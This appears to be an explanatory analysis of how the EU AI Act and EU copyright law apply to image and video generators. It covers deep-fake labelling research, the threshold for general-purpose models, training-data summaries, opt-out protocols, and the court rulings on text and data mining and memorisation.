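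Labels also need to stay on content when it is shared. The law firm Slaughter and May thinks the Code leaves key questions open about AI content on social media. Platforms that only distribute other people's content are not deployers, so Article 50(4) does not require them to label it. A deployer may use a platform's labelling tool if the result is clear enough. If somebody later crops out the label and reposts the picture privately, Article 50(4) does not require anyone to restore it.

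### What labels do to viewers

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that labels weaken the effect of a deep fake but do not remove it. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, US participants watched a one-minute video in which a fictional local official admitted taking a bribe. In the third, British participants watched a fictional vegan influencer confess to eating meat. Before the video, some participants read a warning that it had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video", some read only that deep fakes exist, and some read no warning. The control group in the bribery experiments saw a version in which noise drowned out the confession.

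The table shows how many people in the second and third experiments judged the person guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe, deep fake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Bribe, real recording | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Bribe, confession inaudible | 10.4% | not tested | not tested |
| Eating meat, deep fake | 87.5% | not tested | 56.0% |
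| Eating meat, real recording | 83.3% | not tested | 78.9% |

The specific warning had a large effect, but about half of the people who read it still relied on the deep fake video. Some of them didn't believe the warning, but others did. In the first experiment, 28 of the 52 people who saw the warning and agreed that the video was fake still judged the official guilty because of what he said in it. The groups in the table had only 34 to 60 people each. Clark and Lewandowsky also acknowledge that, because the story was fictional, some participants may have treated the confession as part of the plot and not as evidence.

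A larger study, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), found the same pattern in two experiments with 1,250 British participants each. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deep fake of a witness who accused a local politician of being the driver. A warning lowered their belief in his guilt, but they still thought him guiltier than people who had seen no video did. In the second experiment, some also heard that the witness had convictions for fraud. Together, the warning and this information removed only about half of the video's effect. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people continue to rely on an accusation they know is fake because they have no other explanation of who did it.

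They also point out that their warning appeared alone on the screen for at least five seconds. A small icon in the corner of a picture on a phone is easier to miss, so the EU label may well have less effect. Neither team tested the icon.

Labels also affect what people believe about other content. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, held focus groups and then surveyed more than 1,300 people in the United States and Europe. Survey participants saw news-like posts that paired a true or false text with either a real image or a labelled AI-generated one. Koltermann (2026), in *Transparency Is Not the Same as Truth*, reports that labels reduced belief in false posts with AI-generated images, but also made participants more likely to believe false posts without a label and to doubt true posts with one. Overall, participants became worse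 at telling true from false. Most people in the focus groups still wanted labels.

Other researchers have found the same spillover to unlabelled items, known as the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites a study in which it persisted after participants had learned how the labelling worked. But Spearing and colleagues cite studies in which warnings about AI reduced trust in true and false content alike, and Clark and Lewandowsky's general warning lowered belief in the real confession as well as the fake one. They advise against such general warnings. A website notice saying only that some pictures may come from AI would have the same weakness, and it would not satisfy Article 50, because the duty applies to each deep fake separately.

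### How much should carry a label?

Supporters of broad labelling can point to how much labels reduce false belief, and to people's often poor ability to spot good fakes unaided. They can also cite the implied truth effect, in which every unlabelled deep fake gains credibility from the labels on others. On this view, the Commission is right to include invented people and harmless company videos.

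Critics can reply that people take a label about where a picture came from as a judgement on whether the picture is true. According to the Transparency Code's drafters, labels are not meant to show whether content is trustworthy, but viewers evidently use them that way. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a survey experiment with a representative sample of British adults, found that an AI label on a text made people think it less accurate. Honest publishers are therefore believed less when they label accurate material. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises work by Li and Lu, who found that generated news images lowered trust in the news organisation compared with photographs. Explaining that the image protected someone's privacy reduced the loss of trust but did not remove it.

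Labels could also become less effective if they are used very widely. In an experiment on rental profiles, people distrusted profiles labelled "AI-written" only when they thought they were seeing a mixture of human and AI work. If labels appear on most advertisements and company videos, viewers may stop noticing them, even on a fake confession, where a label matters most. This is an inference from a study of text, and nobody has shown it for the EU icon.

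As with marks, people who set out to deceive will mostly not comply, so much of the benefit depends on fact-checkers and platforms finding the fakes. False labels are also a danger. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, wrongly flagging the real confession as a deep fake cut the share of participants who relied on it from 89.7% to 65.8%. A politician caught on camera could exploit this effect, and Article 50(4) does not prohibit putting an AI label on a genuine recording.

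On balance, the evidence supports labelling realistic pictures of people and events, from which viewers may draw conclusions about what somebody did. The evidence for labelling flattering product pictures is much weaker, because the experiments did not test them. *Unspectacular Feed* reviews research showing that labels warning of harm discourage people from sharing misleading posts more effectively than labels stating only that AI was involved. But deployers can hardly be expected to call their own pictures misleading, so such warnings have to come from someone else.

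## Copyright policies and training-data summaries for general-purpose models

Unlike marks and labels on a generator's output, the copyright policy and training summary concern the material used to train the underlying model. Article 53 of the Act requires them only for general-purpose models, so a company that trains an image or video model must first work out whether its model is general-purpose.

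### When an image or video model is general-purpose

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model as one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different systems. There is no agreed measure of generality, so the European Commission uses training compute as a stand-in. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which do not bind the courts, normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, or FLOP) and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

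The Commission admits that compute is an imperfect proxy, but chose it because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that providers can estimate fairly easily. A model with a billion parameters, the size that recital 98 of the Act associates with generality, typically takes about 10^23 operations to train. The draft guidelines had set the threshold at 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The Commission raised it after concluding that the smaller models among its examples did not represent those the Act should cover, because academic groups and non-profits had trained them only for research.

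A provider can rebut the result. In exceptional cases, a model above the threshold is not general-purpose because it can do only a narrow set of tasks. The Commission's examples include a model trained with 10^24 operations purely to increase the resolution of images, and another trained purely to fill in their missing parts. An unusually versatile model below the threshold can also be general-purpose.

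Text-to-image models fit the definition less clearly than chatbots do. The Commission accepts that they usually have a narrower range of uses, but argues that making many kinds of pictures counts as a wide range of tasks. Recital 99 supports the Commission, although one could object that making a poster, a product shot or a cartoon is the same task of turning a description into a picture. The recital calls large generative models a typical example of general-purpose AI and lists images and video among their outputs.

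The guidelines date from 18 July 2025, and the Commission does not appear to have revised them since. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update, dates them to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another, but it describes the same threshold, so the year is probably an error.

### The calculation for Stable Diffusion

A provider can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of processors, the running time in seconds, the peak speed of each processor and the share of that speed used. The Commission gives the example of an unnamed image model trained for 200,000 processor-hours on Nvidia A100s. Assuming a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, it estimates about 10^23 operations.

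Stable Diffusion 1, a widely used open text-to-image model from 2022, is a useful comparison because its model card reports 150,000 A100-hours. On the Commission's assumptions:

150,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 3 × 10^14 operations per second × 0.5 = 8.1 × 10^22 operations

Stable Diffusion 1's estimated training compute is about a fifth below the threshold of 10^23 operations, assuming 50% utilisation. The model card does not report utilisation, and at 62% the total would pass the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, here a range of 5.7 × 10^22 to 1.05 × 10^23. Stable Diffusion 1 also interprets prompts with a text encoder that OpenAI had trained earlier. Under the guidelines, the compute used to train such borrowed weights counts towards the 10^25 threshold for the most powerful models, but it is unclear whether it counts towards the lower one.

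The calculation therefore does not settle whether Stable Diffusion 1 is a general-purpose model. The Commission could treat it as one despite the shortfall, because it can draw almost anything. As an older model, it would then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

On the same assumptions, a developer reaches 10^23 after about 185,000 A100-hours, or one month on 256 processors. Many developers have gone beyond that. By July 2025 the research institute Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the line, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not?*

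Outsiders often cannot do this calculation for recent models. Black Forest Labs lets anyone download the weights of one version of its image model FLUX.2, but the European Open Source AI Index (2026) found no information about the hardware used to train it. The Commission expects the provider, which has the figures, to document its method and assumptions.

### The four duties in Article 53(1)

Every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market has four basic duties:

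- **Technical documentation (a).** The provider must describe the model's architecture, training process, data, compute and energy use, and give the description to the AI Office on request.
- **Information for downstream developers (b).** Companies that build the model into their own systems must learn what it can and cannot do, how to integrate it, and what kind of data went into it. The provider has to supply this without waiting for a request.
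- **Copyright policy (c).** The provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for finding and respecting opt-outs.
- **Public summary of training content (d).** The provider must fill in the AI Office's template and publish it.

Providers of some open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a training-data summary. In *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the law firm Wilson Sonsini advises providers to check that all four documents are consistent. This is sensible because the AI Office can ask for the confidential documentation and compare it with the provider's public statements.

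The copyright policy must apply throughout the model's life, and one policy may cover all of a provider's models. The opt-outs come from Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive, which lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining (automated analysis) unless the rightholder has expressly reserved the right. The Court of Justice has yet to rule on whether this exception covers the training of generative models, although it has received non-binding advice in the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026).

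### The copyright chapter of the GPAI Code

Article 53 does not describe what a copyright policy must contain, but signatories to the copyright chapter of the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the GPAI Code) commit to write the policy down in one document, keep it up to date and make particular people responsible for it.

When crawling the web, signatories may copy only lawfully accessible content. They may not bypass paywalls or similar barriers, and they must exclude websites that courts or public authorities in the EU have recognised as persistent commercial-scale infringers. They must also obey robots.txt, the file that lists which pages of a website crawlers should avoid, and other recognised opt-out signals.

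Signatories also commit to take proportionate technical steps against infringing output and to forbid infringing uses in their terms. For an image model, the main danger is that it reproduces a training picture almost exactly. Digital Watch's *EU advances AI copyright safeguards through GPAI taskforce discussions* reports that signatories have met to compare such technical measures, which cover data selection, training and deployment.

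Finally, they must name a contact point where rightholders can complain electronically and handle complaints diligently and within a reasonable time. They may refuse complaints that are manifestly unfounded or that repeat an earlier one.

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the Code. Black Forest Labs says it has too, while Adobe says it has not. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported that Meta declined to sign when the Code came out in July 2025, although Meta later signed the Transparency Code on marking. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that did not sign the copyright chapter are still required to have an adequate copyright policy.

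### Opt-out signals and the missing list

A robots.txt file works reasonably well for a newspaper that runs its own website, but badly for a photographer whose pictures appear on her clients' sites, because she doesn't control their files. To exclude a particular crawler, a site also has to know the crawler's name.

Other opt-out signals are attached to the work itself. CEPIC, an association of picture agencies, has asked the AI Office to recognise IPTC metadata, a long-established set of fields inside image files, as a valid opt-out. A reservation in the file can stay with the picture when it is copied to another site, unless the platform deletes the metadata on upload, as many do.

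The GPAI Code commits signatories to respect opt-out protocols that recognised standards bodies have adopted, as well as others that are technically workable, widely used and "generally agreed" in a process at EU level. The Commission is trying to draw up a list of these other protocols with the EU Intellectual Property Office. It plans to publish the list and review it at least every two years, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*.

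Several protocols could be used to opt out of text and data mining. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* names the TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) and TDM·AI, which serve only this purpose, and C2PA and IPTC PLUS, which have their own vocabularies for it. CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?* reports that the Commission's consultation evaluated seven protocols and found strong disagreement. A workshop on 2 June 2026 did not resolve the disagreement, and the Commission postponed a second workshop.

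*Copyright & AI* (2026), an article on a blog run by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, sets out the technology industry's objections. It complains that the Commission shut the industry's trade associations out of the workshops, and argues that none of the seven protocols is fit for purpose. It particularly criticises two of them. French publishers developed TDMRep in a community group of the web standards body W3C, but W3C has not adopted it as a standard. The Creator Assertions Working Group's protocol relies on metadata in each file, which is easily lost and cannot reliably show who owns a work. The article favours having the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains robots.txt, improve the existing protocols.

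The criticism of metadata is fair, but the proposed alternative, a better robots.txt, would not help the photographer, because whoever runs the website would still control the file.

A central registry might help rightholders more. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) reports that the Commission is finalising a study of a registry that would use digital fingerprints. A rightholder could register a picture once, and developers could compare their training images with the registry even if the metadata were missing. Such a registry would still miss some altered pictures. *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to the Commission from Creative Commons, the organisation behind the Creative Commons licences, supports an EU registry. On 19 October, Creative Commons was still reporting that there was no agreed standard and that crawlers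 did not respect even robots.txt.

### The summary template, field by field

Providers must use the European Commission's template to summarise their training content. According to the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the summary must cover all data from every stage of training, including fine-tuning, whether or not copyright protects it.

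| Part of the template | What the provider reports |
|---|---|
| 1.1–1.2 Provider and model | Names and contacts, model version, any model it builds on, date of placing on the EU market |
| 1.3 Training data overall | Size range for each kind of data, type of content, latest collection date, languages. For images the ranges are under 1 million, 1 million to 1 billion, and over 1 billion |
| 2.1 Public datasets | Names of large datasets, general description of the rest |
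| 2.2 Private datasets | Whether rightholders licensed any data, and of what kind. Other private datasets by name only if publicly known, otherwise in general terms |
| 2.3 Scraped data | Crawler names, purposes and behaviour, collection period, types of content and source, main domain names |
| 2.4 User data | Whether users' prompts or other data went into training, and from which services |
| 2.5 Synthetic data | Which AI models generated it |
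| 2.6 Other sources | For example, pictures the provider digitised itself |
| 3.1 Opt-outs | Whether the provider signed the GPAI Code, and which protocols it or its suppliers respected |
| 3.2 Illegal content | General description of how the provider removed it |

For scraped data, the provider ranks internet domains by the amount of content it took from each and lists the top 10%. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large company that scraped 400,000 domains would list 40,000, and a small firm that scraped as many would list 1,000. A wedding photographer's website with 300 pictures would almost certainly appear on neither list. A large photo-sharing site probably would, but only as a single domain name, so its users could not learn from the list whether the crawler took their pictures.

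The list covers only content that the provider scraped or had someone scrape for it. Ready-made public collections, such as snapshots of Common Crawl (a non-profit's archive of the web), go in part 2.1. The provider names these collections but doesn't list the sites in them. Data from a broker goes in part 2.2, where a general description is usually enough. A provider can therefore train on a lot of web content without naming any websites.

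The Commission recommends that providers tell rightholders, on request, whether they scraped a domain that is missing from the list. This is voluntary.

Providers must publish the training-data summary no later than the day they place the model on the market, on their website and wherever they distribute the model, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If they train the model further on new data, they must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. For models from before August 2025, they may leave out information that no longer exists or would be disproportionately hard to recover, as long as they explain the gap. The Commission does not require them to retrain these models where past actions cannot be undone.

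### What providers have disclosed so far

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for training-data summaries in January 2026, five months after the duty to publish them began. They found four, from the model-sharing company Hugging Face, a Swiss public project, a Polish open collaboration and Bria, which makes image models from licensed pictures. Microsoft had published a similar but much less detailed document. The researchers found no such document from Google, OpenAI or Meta.

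*5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, an analysis by the European think tank Open Future, suggested that large providers were stalling until someone else published first. The timing supports this, because many more summaries appeared once the Commission could impose fines. The AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group to which Blankvoort and Pandit belong, counted 39 summaries in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (7 August 2026). Its tracking page, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80.

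The page also lists 46 models that, in the group's preliminary view, need a summary but lack one. They include Google's video model Veo 3.1, OpenAI's Sora 2 and several versions of FLUX.2. Some providers may reply that a release only updates an older model and so doesn't need a summary until August 2027. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* warned of this argument, and the Commission's guidelines leave room for it because they treat everything a provider does after the original large training run as further development of the same model.

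To grade the summaries, Blankvoort and colleagues divided the template into 242 checks, such as whether an entry is complete or understandable, and gave the important ones more weight. One researcher scored each document and another verified the result. The grades for several image and video models follow.

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIBO | Bria | B+ | A+ |
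| Firefly | Adobe | C+ | B+ |
| FLUX.3 | Black Forest Labs | B | C |
| MAI-Image-2.6 | Microsoft | C+ | C |
| GPT Images 2.0 | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Muse Image | Meta | C | D+ |
| Seedance 2.5 | ByteDance | C | D+ |
| Image and video models | Midjourney | D | D+ |

The grades measure how well a provider has filled in the template, which can differ from how much the public learns. The researchers skip checks that do not apply, and the template requires little information about licensed data, so a company that trains only on licensed pictures can earn a high grade with a short document.

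Adobe's sourcing is fairly simple. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Firefly Video Model 2 reports more than a billion images and between 10,000 and a million hours of video. Most came from licensors, commissioned filming and Adobe's own generators. Adobe did not use crawlers, but it did search photo-hosting, museum and educational sites for public-domain material. It did not rely on the text and data mining exception, so it left the opt-out field blank as not applicable. It also did not name the sites it searched, though it could easily have done so.

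The training-data summary for FLUX 3, which generates images and video, shows how a provider can complete the form and still reveal little. Black Forest Labs filled in the *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), reporting more than a billion images and more than a million hours of video. The Commission requires publication by the day a model goes on the EU market, but this summary is dated 1 August, 16 days later. The company used no crawlers and obtained private data under "confidential commercial agreements". It also used images and prompts from API customers who had not opted out.

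In the field on opt-outs, the company writes only that its suppliers "implement a variety of measures to comply with applicable laws". The template requires the company to describe the protocols its suppliers respected, but the company names none.

The entry on public datasets is also hard to interpret. The template defines a dataset as large if it supplies more than 3% of the public data used for any one type of content. Black Forest Labs used public text, images and video, but lists no large dataset. If that is right, the public data for each type must have come from at least 34 datasets. This is possible, but the company names only one, Egocentric-100K, and outsiders cannot check the rest.

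Even so, the template has had some effect. The general *Training Data Disclosure* (2026), which Black Forest Labs had published in June, described a "proprietary mix" of data but gave no size ranges for images and no answer about crawlers.

In August, the AI Accountability Lab found similar gaps elsewhere. No provider had listed the domains it crawled. Most named Common Crawl but not the snapshot they used, and some, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers. Citing the news outlet Euractiv, the group adds that the AI Office is looking into whether the summaries comply, though no formal proceedings have become public.

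### Are the summaries detailed enough to enforce rights?

Under the Act, the summary is meant to help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, enforce their rights. Suppose a photographer suspects that FLUX 3 was trained on her pictures. She can find out that the model used more than a billion images and that some came from unnamed suppliers, but not whether a supplier copied her website or checked for an opt-out. Her best remaining step is to write to the company's complaints contact, who may not give a specific answer.

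Rightholders predicted this when the template appeared. In *AI*, the European Federation of Journalists accused the Commission of caving in to large technology companies and complained that it had repeatedly asked for more detail. In a March 2026 resolution, the European Parliament also called for more transparency and described the existing rules as insufficient.

Developers can object that more detailed disclosure would expose trade secrets and add to their workload. Recital 107 of the Act supports the first objection, since it protects confidential business information and describes the summary as "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". The Commission therefore decided not to require the exact mix of sources. It also holds that a list of individual works would go beyond the "summary" that the Act requires. This is a natural reading, and it means that critics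 who want a searchable list of works are asking for a change in the law.

Secrecy is a weak reason to omit information the template requires. The name of a crawler that identifies itself honestly appears in the logs of every website it visits, and the version of a public dataset is hardly secret. A ranked list of domains is more sensitive, because competitors could learn from it and rightholders could use it in court. But the summary is meant to help rightholders, and the Commission had already weighed the competitive harm when it limited the list to the top 10%.

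The argument that training-data summaries take too much work is even weaker for new models. Pandit and Gahntz, in *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, reply that small developers managed to publish theirs, though those developers may have had simpler data to describe. A company that keeps records of its crawls can rank domains by size with a routine count, and one with a billion images has far more staff to do it than a small developer. The burden is real for older models with missing records, and the Commission already makes allowance for it.

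The AI Office could get rightholders more information without any change in the law by insisting on the domain lists and crawler names that providers now omit. It could not use the template alone to force a company to disclose whether a particular picture was in the training set. The Commission told Parliament that it may revise the template based on experience and will explore other ways for rightholders to get the information they need to license their works and enforce their rights.

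## Whether image models may be trained on protected works without permission

The AI Act does not give anyone a right to train models on protected works. The copyright policy it requires of model providers must follow existing law, mainly the Copyright Directive (EU) 2019/790. Recital 105 of the Act confirms that using protected content requires the rightholder's permission unless a copyright exception applies. A developer with a compliant policy can therefore still infringe copyright, and a photographer would have to sue under national copyright law.

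Training raises a copyright question because it involves copying. Developers usually copy works into a dataset, format them and process them during training and testing (Verfassungsblog, 2025). For an image model, this means downloading each picture, resizing it and loading it into memory, often many times. EU law gives authors control over reproduction in any form, even temporary or partial, so a developer without a licence needs a copyright exception.

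Google has relied on two exceptions in the first generative AI case to reach the Court of Justice. According to *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio, 2026), an article that Google funded, these are the exception for text and data mining and an older one for temporary copies. The older exception covers fleeting copies made as part of a technical process. It fits training badly because developers usually store their datasets, so the dispute is mostly about text and data mining.

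### The two mining exceptions

The directive defines text and data mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. This includes mining images, since recital 8 lists images and sounds among the material people mine. Article 3 creates an exception for research, and Article 4 creates a general one.

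| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as museums and libraries | Anyone, including companies |
| Purpose | Scientific research | Any |
| Access | The copier must have lawful access | The work must be lawfully accessible |
| Can rightholders opt out? | No | Yes |
| Contract terms that forbid mining | Unenforceable | Can be valid |
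| Keeping the copies | For research, including checking results, with appropriate security | As long as the mining requires |

Lawful access includes subscriptions, open-access licences and material freely available online. Neither article lets a developer bypass a paywall or use a pirate collection. Rightholders receive no compensation under either exception. Recital 17 justifies this for Article 3 on the ground that the harm is minimal when only research bodies benefit.

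Both articles permit copying but not publishing the copies. A university that has mined a million photographs cannot rely on Article 3 to put them online for other laboratories. Many image datasets therefore consist of web links and descriptions, and each user has to download the pictures again and find an exception that covers their own copying.

Because this is a directive, member states have written the exceptions into their own laws, with small differences. A researcher in Hamburg relies on German law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive.

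### Who counts as a research organisation

Universities and their libraries qualify as research organisations, as do research institutes and other bodies whose main goal is scientific research, or education that includes it. The body must also be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in its research, or pursue a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. A university therefore does not lose this status merely by earning money from a licence.

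A body does not count as a research organisation if a company with decisive influence over it can get preferential access to its results. Recital 12 describes this influence as control that comes from the body's structure, for example because the company is a shareholder or member.

A university remains a research organisation if a camera maker pays for a doctoral project there and gets the results when everyone else does. If the company instead founds an institute, appoints most of its board and receives each new model six months before outsiders, the institute does not qualify as a research organisation, so it has to use Article 4 and respect opt-outs.

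The case is harder when a sponsor does not control the university but has an exclusive licence to the results. Under the definition's wording, the university keeps its status as a research organisation because the sponsor lacks decisive influence. A rightholder could still argue that the university copied the works to make the sponsor's product and not for scientific research, which Article 3 also requires.

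Recital 11 encourages partnerships between universities and companies, and it allows research organisations to use a private partner's tools for mining. The exception still belongs to the research organisation, so the partner cannot use it for its own projects.

### The case that training is mining

In the leading national case, the German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit association in Hamburg, for copying one of his photographs. LAION had built a dataset of almost six billion links to online pictures with their descriptions, parts of which were used to train Stable Diffusion. To build it, LAION downloaded each picture and used software to check whether the description matched. It took Kneschke's photograph from the website of a picture agency whose terms forbade automated access.

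The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim in September 2024. It applied Germany's version of Article 3, holding that building a dataset can be scientific research if the aim is to gain knowledge later, and that LAION had released the dataset free of charge. Companies' commercial use of the dataset did not change this. Kneschke pointed to LAION's links with Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, but did not show that the company had both decisive influence and preferential access. The law firm REVERA notes that the court left open whether Article 4 would also have applied.

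On 10 December 2025 the Hamburg Higher Regional Court rejected Kneschke's appeal and held that both exceptions covered the copying. It allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

The LAION rulings help developers less than their outcome suggests. The judges only had to assess copying done to compare photographs with their captions, which is plainly a form of analysis. They did not decide that training a generator on the photographs is mining. The Budapest Court of Appeal did not decide this either. According to Mondaq's *AI and the redefinition of law in code*, it treated large-scale web scraping and indexing as mining.

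On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar addressed training itself in his non-binding opinion for the Court of Justice in *Like Company v Google*. Like Company, a publisher of Hungarian news websites, complains that Google used its articles to train the Gemini models and to answer users' questions. It relies on the directive's special right for press publishers, not on copyright.

Advocate General Szpunar considers the two questions about training inadmissible for two reasons, according to the CJEU's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). Nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and training is not an "online use" of a press publication, the only kind of use the publishers' right covers.

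He still answers the questions for completeness. In his view, training involves reproduction, so developers need an exception. After examining the wording, context and purpose of Article 4, he concludes that it permits training on protected works as a rule. According to Cornelißen (2026) in *EuGH-Gutachten*, he sets two limits. First, developers must not use obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites, or get round technical protection. Second, they must respect opt-outs.

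The wording supports him. The definition covers "any" analytical technique and does not limit the information it may produce. When a developer trains a text-to-image model, the software measures how pictures relate to their descriptions and stores the result as numbers. That is close to a typical search for patterns and correlations, even if the developer then uses the patterns to make new pictures.

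Developers can also point to the AI Act's duty to respect opt-outs made under Article 4 of the directive. The duty would make little sense if Article 4 did not apply to training, since an opt-out matters only where the exception would otherwise allow the copying. This is probably the developers' best argument, but it isn't conclusive, because the legislators of 2024 did not amend the directive and may have misjudged what it allowed.

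The Court often follows its Advocates General, but Szpunar warns in his opinion that on the hypothetical questions he sometimes gives only "a provisional view" that he may refine in later cases. His reasoning also concerns language models, and although it should apply to image models, since the definition is the same, he had no evidence about them.

### The case against

Critics argue that legislators did not have anything like image generators in mind when they adopted the text and data mining exception in 2019. They say that mining extracts facts about works, such as how often a motif appears in nineteenth-century posters, whereas a generator uses what makes the works worth looking at and can produce substitutes for them. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* argues that the exception does not suit generative uses. *Technological Determination of AI-Relevant Press and Copyright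 Law* (Hoffmann, 2025) makes the milder point that the exception has not kept up well with the technology.

This argument is weak on the wording alone, because the definition covers analysing data to generate information and doesn't mention what is done with the information afterwards. It is stronger when combined with the three-step test, a rule in international copyright treaties that the directive also applies to its mining exceptions. The test allows an exception only in "certain special cases", and the exception must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably prejudice the rightholder's legitimate interests. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Training Data, Market Dilution, and the Elephant in the Room* argues that the test binds every member of the World Trade Organization and constrains AI training more than most people in the debate admit.

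For pictures, the argument is that selling licences for AI training has become a normal way to exploit a photograph, since photographers and agencies now sell them and companies such as Adobe and Bria train largely on licensed material. On this view, a developer who trains on a photograph for free deprives the photographer of licence income, and the finished model then competes with the photographer for commissions.

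Szpunar considers each of the three conditions and finds that they do not require a different reading of Article 4. According to Schrepel's *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (2026), Szpunar accepts that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue. But he holds that copyright does not protect against competition as such, and that negotiating licences one by one would be costly.

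Schrepel, who writes about competition law, counted 34 points in the opinion that contain claims about the market, 18 of which cite no source. He adds that the lack of a source does not make these claims wrong, and several are standard. But the second condition depends on how licensing markets work, so a court that wanted to depart from the opinion could start with the unsourced claims.

The best answer to the critics is that Article 4 preserves the licensing market for anyone who opts out. A photographer who reserves her rights can refuse to let developers train on her pictures, or charge them for it, so only people who did not object lose income to the exception. But this depends on the opt-out, which does not work well for photographers whose pictures appear on other people's websites.

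Article 3 of the Copyright Directive gives rightsholders no opt-out, so its defenders have to argue that few people may use it. That argument was convincing when universities mined articles to find patterns in them. It is less convincing when a university can train an image generator that a company later sells.

In a March 2026 resolution, the European Parliament sided with rightholders, calling for fair payment when developers use protected works and for EU copyright rules to apply to models on the EU market wherever they were trained. The resolution has no legal force. It also slightly supports the view that current law allows unlicensed training, since Parliament would have less reason to ask for new rules if the existing ones clearly prohibited it.

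*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief that Meta paid for, defends the opt-out as a workable compromise. It argues that copyright still protects creators when a model's output copies their work, so training is not necessarily the best point to intervene. The argument is fair for text, but this protection helps illustrators less, because copyright covers particular pictures and not a style. An illustrator whose clients switch to generated pictures in her style has no claim over the output unless it comes close to one of her own works.

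### Is a memorised work a copy?

Most of the argument so far concerns the copies that developers make while building a model. Another dispute is whether the model itself contains copies of the pictures it was trained on. If the weights contain a copy of a picture, everyone who downloads or hosts the model also copies the picture, even after the training data is gone.

The Munich Regional Court held on 11 November 2025 that a model can contain copies. GEMA, the German collecting society for composers and lyricists, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. The court reasoned that the lyrics must be fixed in the model if users can get them out so easily. It found that lyrics stored only as numerical parameters spread through the network still count as copies, because the law covers copies in any form.

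The court then held that the mining exceptions do not cover this kind of copy. They allow the copies needed to assemble and analyse training data, but a model that retains whole lyrics goes beyond extracting information and reproduces the work. The judgment was open to appeal.

The Munich court objected to the model memorising works, but it did not reject the view that ordinary training falls under Article 4. In that respect its judgment is compatible with Szpunar's opinion. The judgment gives rightholders little help with most pictures in a training set, because users cannot get those pictures back out of the model.

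A week earlier, on 4 November 2025, the High Court in London had reached a different result in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty, a picture agency, originally complained that Stability AI had trained Stable Diffusion on its photographs, but it dropped that claim during the trial because it could not show that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its copyright claim about the model's output. The main copyright claim left was that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country.

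The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a file of weights, can in principle be an infringing copy. But Stable Diffusion's weights do not store the photographs, so in her view they were not copies of them, even though the developers had copied photographs in training. Getty won only a limited trade mark claim over generated pictures that showed its watermark. The judge later gave it permission to appeal on the copyright point.

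The two courts applied different statutes to different evidence. In Munich, ChatGPT's output visibly reproduced the lyrics, while the London court was asked about the model as a whole rather than particular photographs in its output. A judge could therefore accept both results by holding that weights contain only the works the model will reproduce. The reasoning still differs, because the London judge asked whether the weights store the works, whereas the Munich court inferred storage from the output.

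Image models memorise a small number of their training pictures. In 2023, researchers led by Nicholas Carlini took the captions of the 350,000 most frequently duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 images from each. Among the 175 million results, they found near-copies of only about a hundred training pictures. They had chosen the pictures most likely to be reproduced, so the share across the whole training set is probably far lower. On the Munich court's reasoning, the model would contain copies of those hundred pictures and perhaps others that nobody has found.

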